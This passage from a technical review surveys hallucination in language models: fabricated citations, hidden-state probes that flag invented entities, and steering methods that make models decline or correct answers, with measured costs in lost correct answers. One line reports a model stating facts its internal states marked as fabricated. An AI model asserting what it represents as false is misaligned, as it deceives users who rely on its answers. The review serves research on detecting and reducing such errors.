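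In Walters and Wilder's study, every fabricated citation combined a real journal with an article that did not exist. An entity count would include the article as fabricated and the journal as misplaced, so one bad reference could add two or more hallucinated entities to the total.

A reference can also exist without supporting the claim. We can separate this fault from bad references using HalluHard's results for research papers. The middle column below is the total minus the share of claims with a bad reference.

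| Model | Bad reference | Good reference, claim unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, but it hardly changed the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a real paper for something the paper doesn't support. Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Search may have helped Opus 4.5 more because it relied more on encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often.

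These studies all ask models for references, which may produce more fabrications than ordinary writing does. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) therefore includes a condition that doesn't request references, to test whether models add them anyway. Fabrications also reach finished work. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that an investigation of 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them.

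Automatic checking is harder on real cases than on artificial ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a test, CiteAudit, in which GPT-5.2's F1 score for spotting fake citations fell from 96% on generated examples to 33% on real ones. A study that used GPT-5.2 to label references would first need to check its accuracy on real model output.

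### Famous and obscure papers

*GhostCite* (2026) also found that when the researchers repeated a request, the citations that recurred most often were to real, famous papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a widely used method for analysing images. Invented citations varied more between runs. Similarly, models in the biomedical study rarely repeated fabricated references already circulating in the literature and generally made up new ones. Checking references against a list of known fakes would therefore catch few fabrications.

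The share of invalid citations in *GhostCite* rose steadily with the publication year the model gave, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. Models can't have read papers that appeared after their training data ends, which explains the high rates in the last few years. The earlier rise may reflect fame, since older papers have had more time to gather citations and become well known, but *GhostCite* did not separate age from fame. In a test of steering, prompts about recent work would produce many fabricated entities to remove and few supported ones to lose.

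### The models that researchers have steered

Steering requires access to a model's hidden states, which the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not give outsiders. Researchers have mostly steered small models with published weights. The four models Raj used have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and other common choices, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, date from 2024. The open models in HalluHard are newer and far larger, and one of them, Kimi K2, has about a trillion parameters.

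Small models generally make more errors. On HalluHard's legal cases, the rate fell from 77.3% for GPT-5-nano to 63.5% for GPT-5-mini and 52.8% for the full-size GPT-5 without reasoning. In the KGHaluBench results above, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly, so steering either of them towards caution would prevent many errors and lose relatively few correct answers. The same steering would put more true details at risk in a model like Fable 5.1, which answers about two-thirds of a difficult question set correctly.

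For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic used a tool that translates hidden states into short descriptions to examine conversations its monitoring had flagged as concerning. Most of these conversations came from an early version of the model. Anthropic repeatedly found cases where the model invented facts while its hidden states represented them as fabrications.

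## Detecting a fabricated entity from hidden states

If a model's hidden states differ when it invents something, a probe may detect the difference while the model is still writing. Obeso and colleagues trained such probes on labels from their search-based annotator. A probe can't check facts against outside sources, but once trained it needs no search and adds almost no computation.

### How the probe works

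The probe takes in each token's hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the network, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. It calculates

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one learned weight for each entry of h, and b is a learned constant. The product w·h is the sum of each entry of h times its weight, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This number, p, estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity.

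An entity's score is the highest p among its tokens. If the three tokens of "Halvard Medal" in Text A had p of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the entity's score would be 0.7. The network computes a token's hidden state only after it has chosen that token, so a high score cannot prevent the token, but the system can still use the score to decide to stop or rewrite the sentence.

Training is harder because the annotator labels whole spans, and often only part of a span is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits. Suppose the probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.90. These scores correctly locate the error, but the usual per-token loss, −ln p, would penalize the first three because the whole span is labeled "hallucinated". Those three tokens would contribute 9.7 to the loss, and "02" would contribute only 0.1.

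Obeso and colleagues therefore added a span-maximum loss, which applies only to the highest score in each span. In this example the loss is 0.1, so training barely changes the probe. For a supported span, the loss pushes every token's score down, since one high score would cause a false alarm. Training starts with the ordinary loss, which gives feedback on every token, and gradually shifts to the span-maximum loss.

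The linear probe trains only w and b and leaves the model unchanged. A second version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small additions to the weights of the layers before the probe. These adapters improve detection but can damage the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, adapters trained without a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities lowered accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU from 70.9% to 63.4%. With the penalty, accuracy was 71.2% and detection was nearly as good.

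### Results on long text

The main measure is AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated entity higher than a randomly chosen supported one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Recall is the share of hallucinated entities the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 10% of supported ones.

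| Method | LongFact, AUC | LongFact, recall | HealthBench (medical), AUC | TriviaQA (short answers), AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

If 10 of 100 entities are hallucinated, the probe with adapters flags about 7 of them at this threshold, along with 9 of the 90 supported ones, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. Deleting every flagged entity would reduce the hallucination rate from 10% to about 3%, and retention would be 90%. By the earlier rule for weighing true entities against false ones, deletion is worthwhile if a false entity does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a true one does good.

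These figures measure agreement with the annotator, so a probe could score well partly by copying its scepticism about obscure details.

### Why uncertainty scores do worse

The first three methods in the table measure the model's uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the chosen token was improbable, and entropy is high when the probability was spread over many tokens. Both also rise with uncertainty about wording. After "Ingrid Solvang was born", a model that can correctly give her date and place of birth may still split its probability between "in" and "on".

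Semantic entropy is meant to avoid this. For each entity, Obeso and colleagues had the model write ten continuations from just before it, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the continuations were spread across the groups. This works best when there is only one right answer. A biography can continue in many true ways, so a wide spread may mean only that the model knows several facts. The method also requires ten extra samples per entity.

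Asking a model to check its own answer worked poorly for long answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked models whether a given sentence in the model's own answer contained a hallucination, the AUC was 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for short ones.

Yeh and colleagues tested five uncertainty scores on HalluEntity, their set of labelled biographies. With Llama 3 8B, token probability, entropy and a third score that adjusts for alternative wordings all had an AUC of 0.57. At the threshold with its best balance of precision and recall, the third score flagged every unit of text. A fourth score, SAR, which gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the sentence's meaning, reached an AUC of 0.67.

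The best score, Focus, reached 0.78. It uses only keywords, such as names and nouns, and raises a word's score if the words it depends on were uncertain. At its best threshold, it found 66% of the hallucinated units, and 38% of its flags were correct. Part of its advantage probably comes from ignoring HalluEntity's neutral units, such as commas. It often flagged correct names, including the film title *A Bronx Tale*.

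The HalluEntity and LongFact results are not directly comparable, because ChatGPT wrote the HalluEntity biographies but other models supplied the probabilities. The scores therefore measured the uncertainty of the models reading the text, not of the model that wrote it. Newer methods have made limited progress on the same data. *Enoki* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.78 for GPT-5.2 prompted to find errors, and 0.80 for a system that extracts facts and explicitly verifies them. That system did much better on average precision, which penalises false alarms more heavily, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.37 for GPT-5.2 and 0.40 for Focus.

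Probes have a smaller advantage on short answers, and sometimes none. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, entropy had an AUC of 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. This test may be unusually easy, since Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used 500 TriviaQA questions without that filter and tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. In the five largest, the average probability of the answer's tokens beat a probe by 0.02 to 0.10 AUC, according to their table. However, they trained on far fewer examples than Obeso and colleagues, and used hidden states only from the position just before the answer and from the answer's first few tokens.

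### From short answers to long text

Short answers are much easier to label than long text, so a probe trained on them would be useful if it also worked on long text such as biographies. Obeso and colleagues found that such probes transferred only partly. Linear probes trained on TriviaQA had an AUC about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long text, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 AUC on short answers, compared with probes trained on short answers.

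A likely reason is that a probe can do well on short answers by recognising hard questions. This helps little within one biography, where the true and false entities have the same subject. The probe has to distinguish Solvang's correct date of birth from her incorrect birthplace in the same sentence.

The signal may also differ between datasets. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) studied three models of about 7 billion parameters on three datasets of prewritten true and false answers. Most of the detectable difference lay along a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states for true and false answers. Removing this direction reduced detection to chance. But the directions from different datasets were roughly at right angles to each other, so a direction learned from one dataset would be little help in detecting false answers in another.

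The same experiments suggest that complicated probes are unnecessary for prewritten answers, since a linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve alternatives. The models did not write these answers, and Lee, Seo and Lim limit their conclusions to this setting. For long text, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes and small neural networks on the annotations that Obeso and colleagues released, using Qwen2.5-7B. Both types of probe beat uncertainty scores.

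Two other follow-ups show how test results can mislead. *PARALLAX* (2026) examines flaws in how benchmarks are constructed. In one detection method, the hidden state that was supposed to precede the answer already contained information about the answer's text, because the researchers had given the model that text. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, trained a probe to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers to medical questions were correct. Its AUC was 0.716 on held-out data from the original collection and 0.610 on an independent test set. Liu attributes most of the drop to a different sampling temperature. Steering can also change a model's hidden states and wording, so a probe trained on the original model may not be as accurate on the steered one.

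### The writer's knowledge or signs of error

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters for each of five models, then ran each model on text the others had written. The AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. This makes it less certain that a probe detects the writer's awareness that it is making something up.

When Llama reads a biography by Gemma, Llama's hidden states can't contain Gemma's uncertainty, except where the wording reveals it. The probe must therefore rely on the text and what Llama learned in training. It may detect a conflict between the two, such as when the biography says Solvang was born in Bergen but Llama learned that he was born in Trondheim. Or it may detect general signs of error, such as a very specific claim about an obscure person.

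Some results suggest that detection depends partly on what the detecting model knows. Larger models were better detectors, and every model was better at finding errors in text by smaller models than in text by larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state true facts that a small detector doesn't know and so can't distinguish from errors. But the larger models also had more adapter parameters, which may account for part of their advantage.

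In *Grounding Probes* (2026), one model reads retrieved documents and an answer that another model wrote from them. A linear probe on the reader's hidden states detected whether the documents supported the answer, with an AUC of 0.879 to 0.894. The reader could compare the answer with the documents, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise an invented fact about Solvang without such documents.

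The probes were usually slightly better on the model's own text, so the writer's own knowledge may still contribute. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing true and false entities of the same type and obscurity, such as correct and incorrect birth years of equally little-known botanists. If the probe did much worse on these pairs, it would be relying largely on general signs of error.

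### Stopping when the score is high

In the simplest intervention, the system monitors the probe's score at every token without changing the hidden states. If any score exceeds a threshold, the system stops and replaces the answer with something like "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using probes whose adapters were trained with the penalty for changing the model's outputs.

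With a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 100 questions, correct answers therefore fell from about 21.2 to 9.6, and wrong answers from about 54.9 to 9.5.

| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
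| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

The 70B model lost 55% of its correct answers and 83% of its wrong ones. If it had withheld the same number of answers at random, it would have lost 75% of both. The probe is therefore selective, but a user would notice the loss of correct answers, which ranged from 46% to 71% across the five models. Obeso and colleagues conclude that a meaningful reduction in hallucinations currently requires losing about half of the correct answers, which makes the method impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness.

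The trade still looks favourable on SimpleQA because most of the original answers were wrong. For the 70B model, stopping is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. In the earlier example, where only 10 of the 100 entities were false, a false entity had to do more than 1.25 times as much harm as a correct one did good.

Stopping at the first flagged entity would work badly for biographies. If the threshold flags 10% of supported entities, each independently, a biography with 20 supported entities has only a 12% chance of being completed. False alarms probably cluster in some biographies, so the chance may be higher, but most readers would still receive an unfinished text or a refusal. Removing or correcting individual entities would preserve more of the text. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to find hallucinated entities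 and to grade attempts to correct them.

### Why predicting an error is not the same as controlling it

The probe's weights, w, can also serve as a steering vector that moves the hidden state away from "hallucinated", but lowering the error score doesn't specify the right answer. The same w has to work for every subject, so it can't encode that Solvang was born in Trondheim. If the model never learned her birthplace, moving along w won't supply it. Llama 3.1 8B also has little computation left after layer 30, so an edit there can't make the earlier layers look up the birthplace again.

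Another problem is that a good detector may use information unrelated to the error. For example, a hidden state might have two entries, where the first is the technicality of the text, plus 3 if the entity is hallucinated, and the second is the technicality alone. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 3 for every hallucinated entity and 0 for every supported one, so w = (1, −1) is a perfect probe. But if hallucinated and supported entities occur in equally technical text, their average states differ by (3, 0). Steering along −w would lower the first entry as intended, but it would also raise the second, which represents only technicality.

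Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this effect with a series of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, Σ describes how the states vary within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is an adjustable setting. When λ is small, the direction corrects for the variation within groups, much as the subtraction did in the example. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the direction approaches Δμ.

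For truthfulness, they tested three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA. They set the strength of each direction so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probe direction shifted the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did, even though Δμ was a much weaker detector. For positive and negative sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, so the size of the gap depends on the property.

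Sadeghi and Becker also found that detection transferred between models better than steering did. They transferred directions with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance, while the transferred Δμ kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. The probe did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but most pairs were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance.

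A direction may also carry information that the model needs to do the task. Liu studied medical questions that a model answered correctly in at least 60% of its attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe identified these failures better than chance, but none of 29 steering configurations reliably corrected them. The same code changed how often the model refused requests, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result.

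About 88% of the direction for these failures overlapped with the general difference between correct and incorrect answers. Steering along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the failure signal from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Liu concludes that the failure signal is entangled with the computation that produces correct answers. The probe was still useful for deciding which answers to withhold.

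Other attempts have also failed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction for correctness, including a probe's weights and a difference of averages. None consistently improved answers to new questions, though the tests were small. One method raised the reward it was trained on but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. Roy and colleagues also found no corrections in a steering test with their seven models.

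*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports one positive result, using a correctness direction learned from 200 questions and tested on 617 others. Steering Qwen2-7B along this direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. The effect exceeded the control's by at least 4 points in all six models tested, so the direction did influence the answers. But the 9.1 points are the difference between steering most strongly one way and most strongly the opposite way. Some of that difference may come from making the answers worse at one end, so the gain over the unsteered model could be much smaller.

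## Steering a model to decline questions about unknown entities

If a model never learned Ingrid Solvang's birthplace, steering can't supply it, but it might make the model answer "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer such as "Bergen". The difficulty is doing this without also making the model decline questions about people it has learned a lot about.

### Latents for known and unknown names

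Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this distinction in Google's Gemma 2 models, using published sparse autoencoders for every layer. They worked in four steps:

1. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the model fill in attributes of each one.
2. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.
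3. They ran the model on prompts containing each name, and recorded which latents were active at the name's last token.
4. They scored each latent by how much more often it was active for one group than for the other.

For known entities, the score is

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

where f_known and f_unknown are the shares of known and unknown entities for which the latent is active. The score for unknown entities, s_unknown, is the same difference reversed.

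Ferrando and colleagues ranked latents by their lowest score across the four entity types, where a score is the fraction of known entities that activate the latent minus the fraction of unknown ones that do. Suppose a latent is active for 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones, but for 60% of known songs and 20% of unknown ones. It scores 0.85 on players and 0.40 on songs, so its lowest score is at most 0.40. This ranking favours latents that respond to familiarity in general over those that respond to, say, famous athletes. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

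The best latents were in the middle of the network, around layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The top "known" latent activated on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The top "unknown" latent activated on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the unknown latents activated more often and the known latents less often, as expected.

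The sorting is coarse, however. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model may guess some attributes correctly, or know an entity but not the attributes they tested. A known entity can also have many details the model doesn't know. The model that wrote Text A got 15 of Solvang's 20 entities right, so this rule would probably count her as known even though the model invented a medal for her.

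### Refusal on demand

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these latents affect the behaviour of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to refuse some questions it could not answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. For each question, they added a latent's direction to the hidden states at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. A program then counted the answers that contained common refusal phrases.

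Without steering, the model refused some of the questions. Adding the unknown direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity. Adding the known direction slightly reduced refusals and could also make the model fabricate answers. For example, the unsteered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when the known direction was added.

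Ferrando and colleagues also tried the opposite of adding the unknown direction. They changed the model's weights so that no component could write along it:

W′ = W − W dᵀd

Here W is a weight matrix whose output goes into the hidden state, and d is the direction, written as a unit-length row vector. Refusals fell sharply, so the direction appears to be part of what makes the chat model refuse, even though the autoencoders came from the base model, which was trained only to continue text. Chat training may have reused a distinction that the base model had already learned.

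Ferrando and colleagues steered strongly, with α between 400 and 550, about twice the norm (length) of the hidden state at the relevant layers. As a control, they ran the same test with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. They found similar patterns but weaker effects in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Steering with the same unknown direction also made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player, so steering can remove valid answers. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because this is a single example and the 100-question test covered only unknown entities.

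### Why the same push affects famous names

The refusal about a famous player is unsurprising because the steering is so strong. If a hidden state has norm N, its component along any direction (how far it points that way) is between −N and N. Adding a vector of length 2N along the unknown direction raises that component to between N and 3N. After steering, even the most famous player's hidden state has a component in that direction at least as large as any unsteered state of norm N could have.

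Weaker steering could be more selective. Suppose a model refuses to answer whenever its "unknown" score is above 2. A famous player scores −3 and an invented one scores 1, so the model answers questions about both. If steering adds 2 to every score, the scores become −1 and 3, and the model refuses only questions about the invented player. If it adds 6, they become 3 and 7, and the model refuses questions about both.

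In this simplified model, adding a constant is the same as lowering the threshold for refusal. It can use an existing gap between known and unknown entities but can't widen it. If an obscure real player scored 1.5, no constant would make the model refuse a question about the invented player and still answer one about the real player. In real networks, later layers respond to the change in more complicated ways. But the same vector is still added for every question, so its selectivity has to come from differences that already exist in the model.

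### How the direction may work

Ferrando and colleagues also examined how the steering interferes with recall. They used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of the model into another to find which ones matter. They copied states from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones. They found, as earlier research had in other models, that early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads carry the entity's attributes from there to the position where the answer begins.

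Those later heads attended more strongly to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown direction at the last token of the name reduced this attention, even when the entity was known, while adding the known direction increased it. Ferrando and colleagues also steered with random vectors of the same norm for comparison. In Gemma 2 9B, the unknown latents had subtler effects on attention, which fits their weaker effect on refusals.

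If this account is right, steering may prevent the model from recalling facts about a famous player, not just make it decline to share them. Steering with the known direction would instead make the model attend more to a name such as Wilson Brown, even though it has no facts to retrieve.

The latents had a smaller effect on the model's answers about whether it knows an entity than on its refusals. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" when asked "Are you sure you know" a given entity, even if the entity was unknown. Adding the unknown direction weakened this tendency for known entities, and adding the known direction slightly strengthened it for unknown ones. Steering can therefore change how often a model refuses without making it much better at reporting what it knows.

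A model can recognize a name without knowing the requested detail, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict whether a particular answer will be wrong. They excluded refusals and used the hidden state just before the answer. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, the best latent separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". This latent is closer to what is needed for biographies than the entity latents are, but its AUC is modest, and the refusal experiment used the entity latents.

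### A replication in which the model invented more

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino (2026) repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model about ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best single latent, at layer 31, distinguished known from unknown entities across types with an AUC of 0.814, and the signal was again strongest in the middle layers.

Simpler methods distinguished known from unknown entities at least as well as the latent. A linear probe one layer later had an AUC of 0.887, and a difference of averages had 0.859. The 95% intervals for the latent (0.731 to 0.898) and the probe (0.823 to 0.941) overlap, and Vicentino regards the two as statistically indistinguishable. The latent's advantage is that researchers can interpret it. Even if refusal depended only on this latent, no threshold on it could cleanly separate known from unknown entities.

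Steering with the single best latent had no effect on refusal calibration, which is how well refusals match what the model doesn't know. Vicentino then ablated the 200 top-ranked latents together (0.3% of the autoencoder's latents), removing their contribution to the hidden state. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations compared with ablating 200 random latents. Vicentino reports that earlier work by Al-Qurashi ablated much larger sets, and that random sets of that size had as much effect as the chosen ones. The new result therefore looked like a success.

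When a Claude model graded the answers, the ablation turned out to have made the tested model invent more, including on questions it had previously answered correctly or without committing itself. On questions about known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct answers fell from 8% to 0%. The remaining answers, which may have been refusals or other non-answers, fell from 30% to 23%.

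This is why the title contrasts induction with calibration. A calibrating intervention would make the model decline more often when it lacks knowledge and answer as before when it has the knowledge. Vicentino found latents that could induce hallucinations. Comparing them with random latents showed that the choice of latents mattered, but determining whether the change was an improvement required grading the answers.

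The baseline is strange, though, because the model answered only 8% of questions about "known" entities correctly. Unless the questions or the grading were much harder than Ferrando and colleagues', these entities can't count as known in their sense. With so few correct answers to lose, the fall to zero is also a poor guide to what would happen when the model usually answers well.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives another reason for caution about latents chosen for their ability to predict. It tests latents associated with errors on multiple-choice questions by steering with each at three strengths. If such a latent controlled the answer, stronger steering should have a larger effect. The effect grew with each increase in strength in only 51.8% of 8,256 latent-question pairs, compared with 46.6% for random latents.

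### Invented diseases, proteins and people

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, had more success, with a smaller model and a direction built for the purpose. They use "confabulation" to mean inventing facts about an unknown entity. They wrote about 1,500 prompts in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports, medicine and law. Roughly half concerned real things and the rest concerned invented ones, such as the disease "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder". They checked the invented names with a search engine to make sure nothing significant came up.

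The steering vector was computed from hidden states of Llama 3 8B at layer 14 of 32, recorded just before the first token of each answer. Sparse principal component analysis first found a few directions along which these states vary, each involving only some of the vector's entries. The steering vector was the difference between the average states for real and invented entities, taken within those directions. A vector made from the celebrity prompts alone was enough to steer all eight categories.

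Stronger steering away from confabulation steadily reduced it. The unsteered model listed headaches and facial pain among the early signs of Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder. The steered model replied that there was no such disorder and that it appeared to be fictional.

Ardoin and colleagues also tested steering on questions about real entities. At moderate strengths, the model still answered most of them. It began to "forget" real entities only at extreme strengths. They conclude that there may be a useful middle range of strengths, as in the simplified example above, where a moderate push affected only the invented player. The range probably depends on the model, since steering damaged answers about real entities more in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 14-billion-parameter version.

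Strong steering also made some answers incoherent. For the same reduction in confabulation, the sparse vectors caused less incoherence than a plain difference of averages, but they still caused some.

Another test suggests that the direction depends on the question as well as the name. Classifiers trained on prompts that ask for facts about celebrities were about 90% to 94% accurate on the other categories. When Ardoin and colleagues trained classifiers on prompts that asked for the last letter of the same names, or whether the names rhymed with "morning", accuracy was close to 50%, which is chance. The hidden state before the answer seems to reflect both whether the model has to retrieve knowledge about an entity and whether it can retrieve it.

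The study's main weakness is its scoring. Another language model judges the answers, and its labels matched human labels 95% of the time. But it was instructed only to label whether an answer gives some information about the entity, or else gives none or denies that the entity exists. It was not instructed to check whether the information is true. The unsteered model wrote that Hangzhou Xiaoshan International Airport, a real airport in China, serves over 1.5 million passengers a day. That would be more than 500 million a year, several times the traffic of any airport, but the answer would count as successful retrieval.

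A model can also reject one fabrication while producing another. Asked about "The Song of Seraphim", an invented piece by the invented composer Ansel Roemer, the unsteered model replied that Charles Gounod had actually composed it in 1868. This reply would still count as a hallucination in an entity count, so the results for invented names can't be read as entity hallucination rates.

### Training the effect into the model

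The methods so far add the same vector to every question, whether or not the model knows the answer. CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning) removes this limitation by training part of one layer to push known and unknown questions in opposite directions. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, describe three steps:

1. The model answers each question ten times. A question is known if at least seven answers are correct and unknown if at least seven are wrong. Questions in between belong to neither group.
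2. At the last token of each question, the researchers record the hidden state, a, at a chosen layer. They average the states for each group and take the difference, v = (unknown average) − (known average). The target state is a + αv for an unknown question and a − αv for a known one.
3. They train part of that layer so that its output moves towards the targets, then put the new weights back into the model.

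The quantity to minimise is

L = E_unknown ‖a + αv − a′‖² + E_known ‖a − αv − a′‖²

where a is the original state, a′ is the state that the layer produces during training, and E is the average over a group of questions. The loss doesn't involve the words of any answer. The labels come from the ten trial answers, so once training is over, the layer has to tell the two kinds of question apart by itself.

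In the one-number example, adding a constant of 2 moved the scores of −3 and 1 to −1 and 3, leaving the gap between them at 4. CASAL's targets would be −5 and 3, which would widen the gap to 8. How well this works on new questions depends on how accurately the layer sorts them into the two groups.

Yang and colleagues report that CASAL reduces hallucinations by about 30–40% on short questions. Their hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer and gets wrong, so refusals lower it directly. The table gives the results for questions from sources not used in training.

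| Test questions | Hallucination rate, unknown | Refusals, known | Accuracy, known |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, web questions | 50.7% → 32.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 90.1% |
| PopQA, second group | 74.4% → 23.4% | 18.2% → 19.1% | 91.1% → 84.3% |
| EntityQA, after training on TriviaQA | 50.7% → 11.7% | 12.9% → 13.8% | 95.8% → 95.8% |

The last row looks best but is the least certain. Its starting hallucination and accuracy rates, 50.74% and 95.82%, are identical to those for TriviaQA's web questions, but another table in the paper lists the original model's accuracy on EntityQA as 88.59%. The baseline may have been copied from the wrong dataset, in which case the true improvement could be larger or smaller.

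In that other table, which covers all three datasets, accuracy on known questions falls from 91.1% to 85.1% on PopQA but changes little on TriviaQA (95.8% to 95.3%) and EntityQA (88.6% to 89.9%). Refusals on known questions change by about two points or less on each dataset. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning hardly change either.

Three standard ways of training a model to abstain gave similar results. On the second group of PopQA questions, their hallucination rates were 24.0% to 24.9% and their accuracy on known questions was 81.0% to 85.7%. CASAL's clearer advantage is its efficiency. With 640 training examples, it matched methods that used 12,800, and it used over 30 times less computation per token than a common lightweight form of training.

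Yang and colleagues also compared CASAL with contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference between average activations while the model runs. The two had similar hallucination rates on unknown questions, but the added vector lowered accuracy on questions the model could previously answer. A fixed vector would be expected to cause this kind of loss.

### The cost on known questions

In the PopQA results, refusals and accuracy on known questions add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably covers only the questions that the model answered. If so, multiplying accuracy by the share of questions answered gives the number of correct answers per 100 known questions. This number falls from 88.2 to 79.5 on TriviaQA's web questions and from 74.5 to 68.2 on PopQA, so the model keeps roughly nine in ten of its correct answers.

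Only some of the lost answers become refusals. Wrong answers per 100 known questions rise from 3.8 to 8.8 on TriviaQA and from 7.3 to 12.7 on PopQA. The hallucination rate excludes these errors because it covers only unknown questions.

The overall effect therefore depends on what people ask. On TriviaQA, CASAL prevents about 18 wrong answers per 100 unknown questions and adds about 5 per 100 known ones. If fewer than about a fifth of the questions were unknown, total wrong answers would rise. On PopQA, that threshold is about a tenth. These figures are rough, since each accuracy has a margin of error of one or two points and the tests leave out questions that the model gets right about half the time, which are the hardest for any method that has to decide whether to answer.

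Yang and colleagues tested only short answers and left long text to future work. A short question usually calls for one fact, which the model either has learned or hasn't, but a biography contains many. Declining to write Text A would prevent 5 false entities but also lose 15 true ones, which is worthwhile only if a false entity does more than three times as much harm as a true one does good. If the model goes ahead because Solvang's name is familiar, it makes that decision at the end of the request and can't base it on the Halvard Medal, which the request didn't mention.

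## Steering a model towards true answers

CASAL and the entity latents change whether a model answers a question. Other steering methods try to change the answer itself, for example from "Bergen" to "Trondheim" when a model is writing about where Solvang was born. This can work only when the model has learned the right answer but fails to use it, so how much these methods can achieve depends on how often that happens.

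### Inference-Time Intervention

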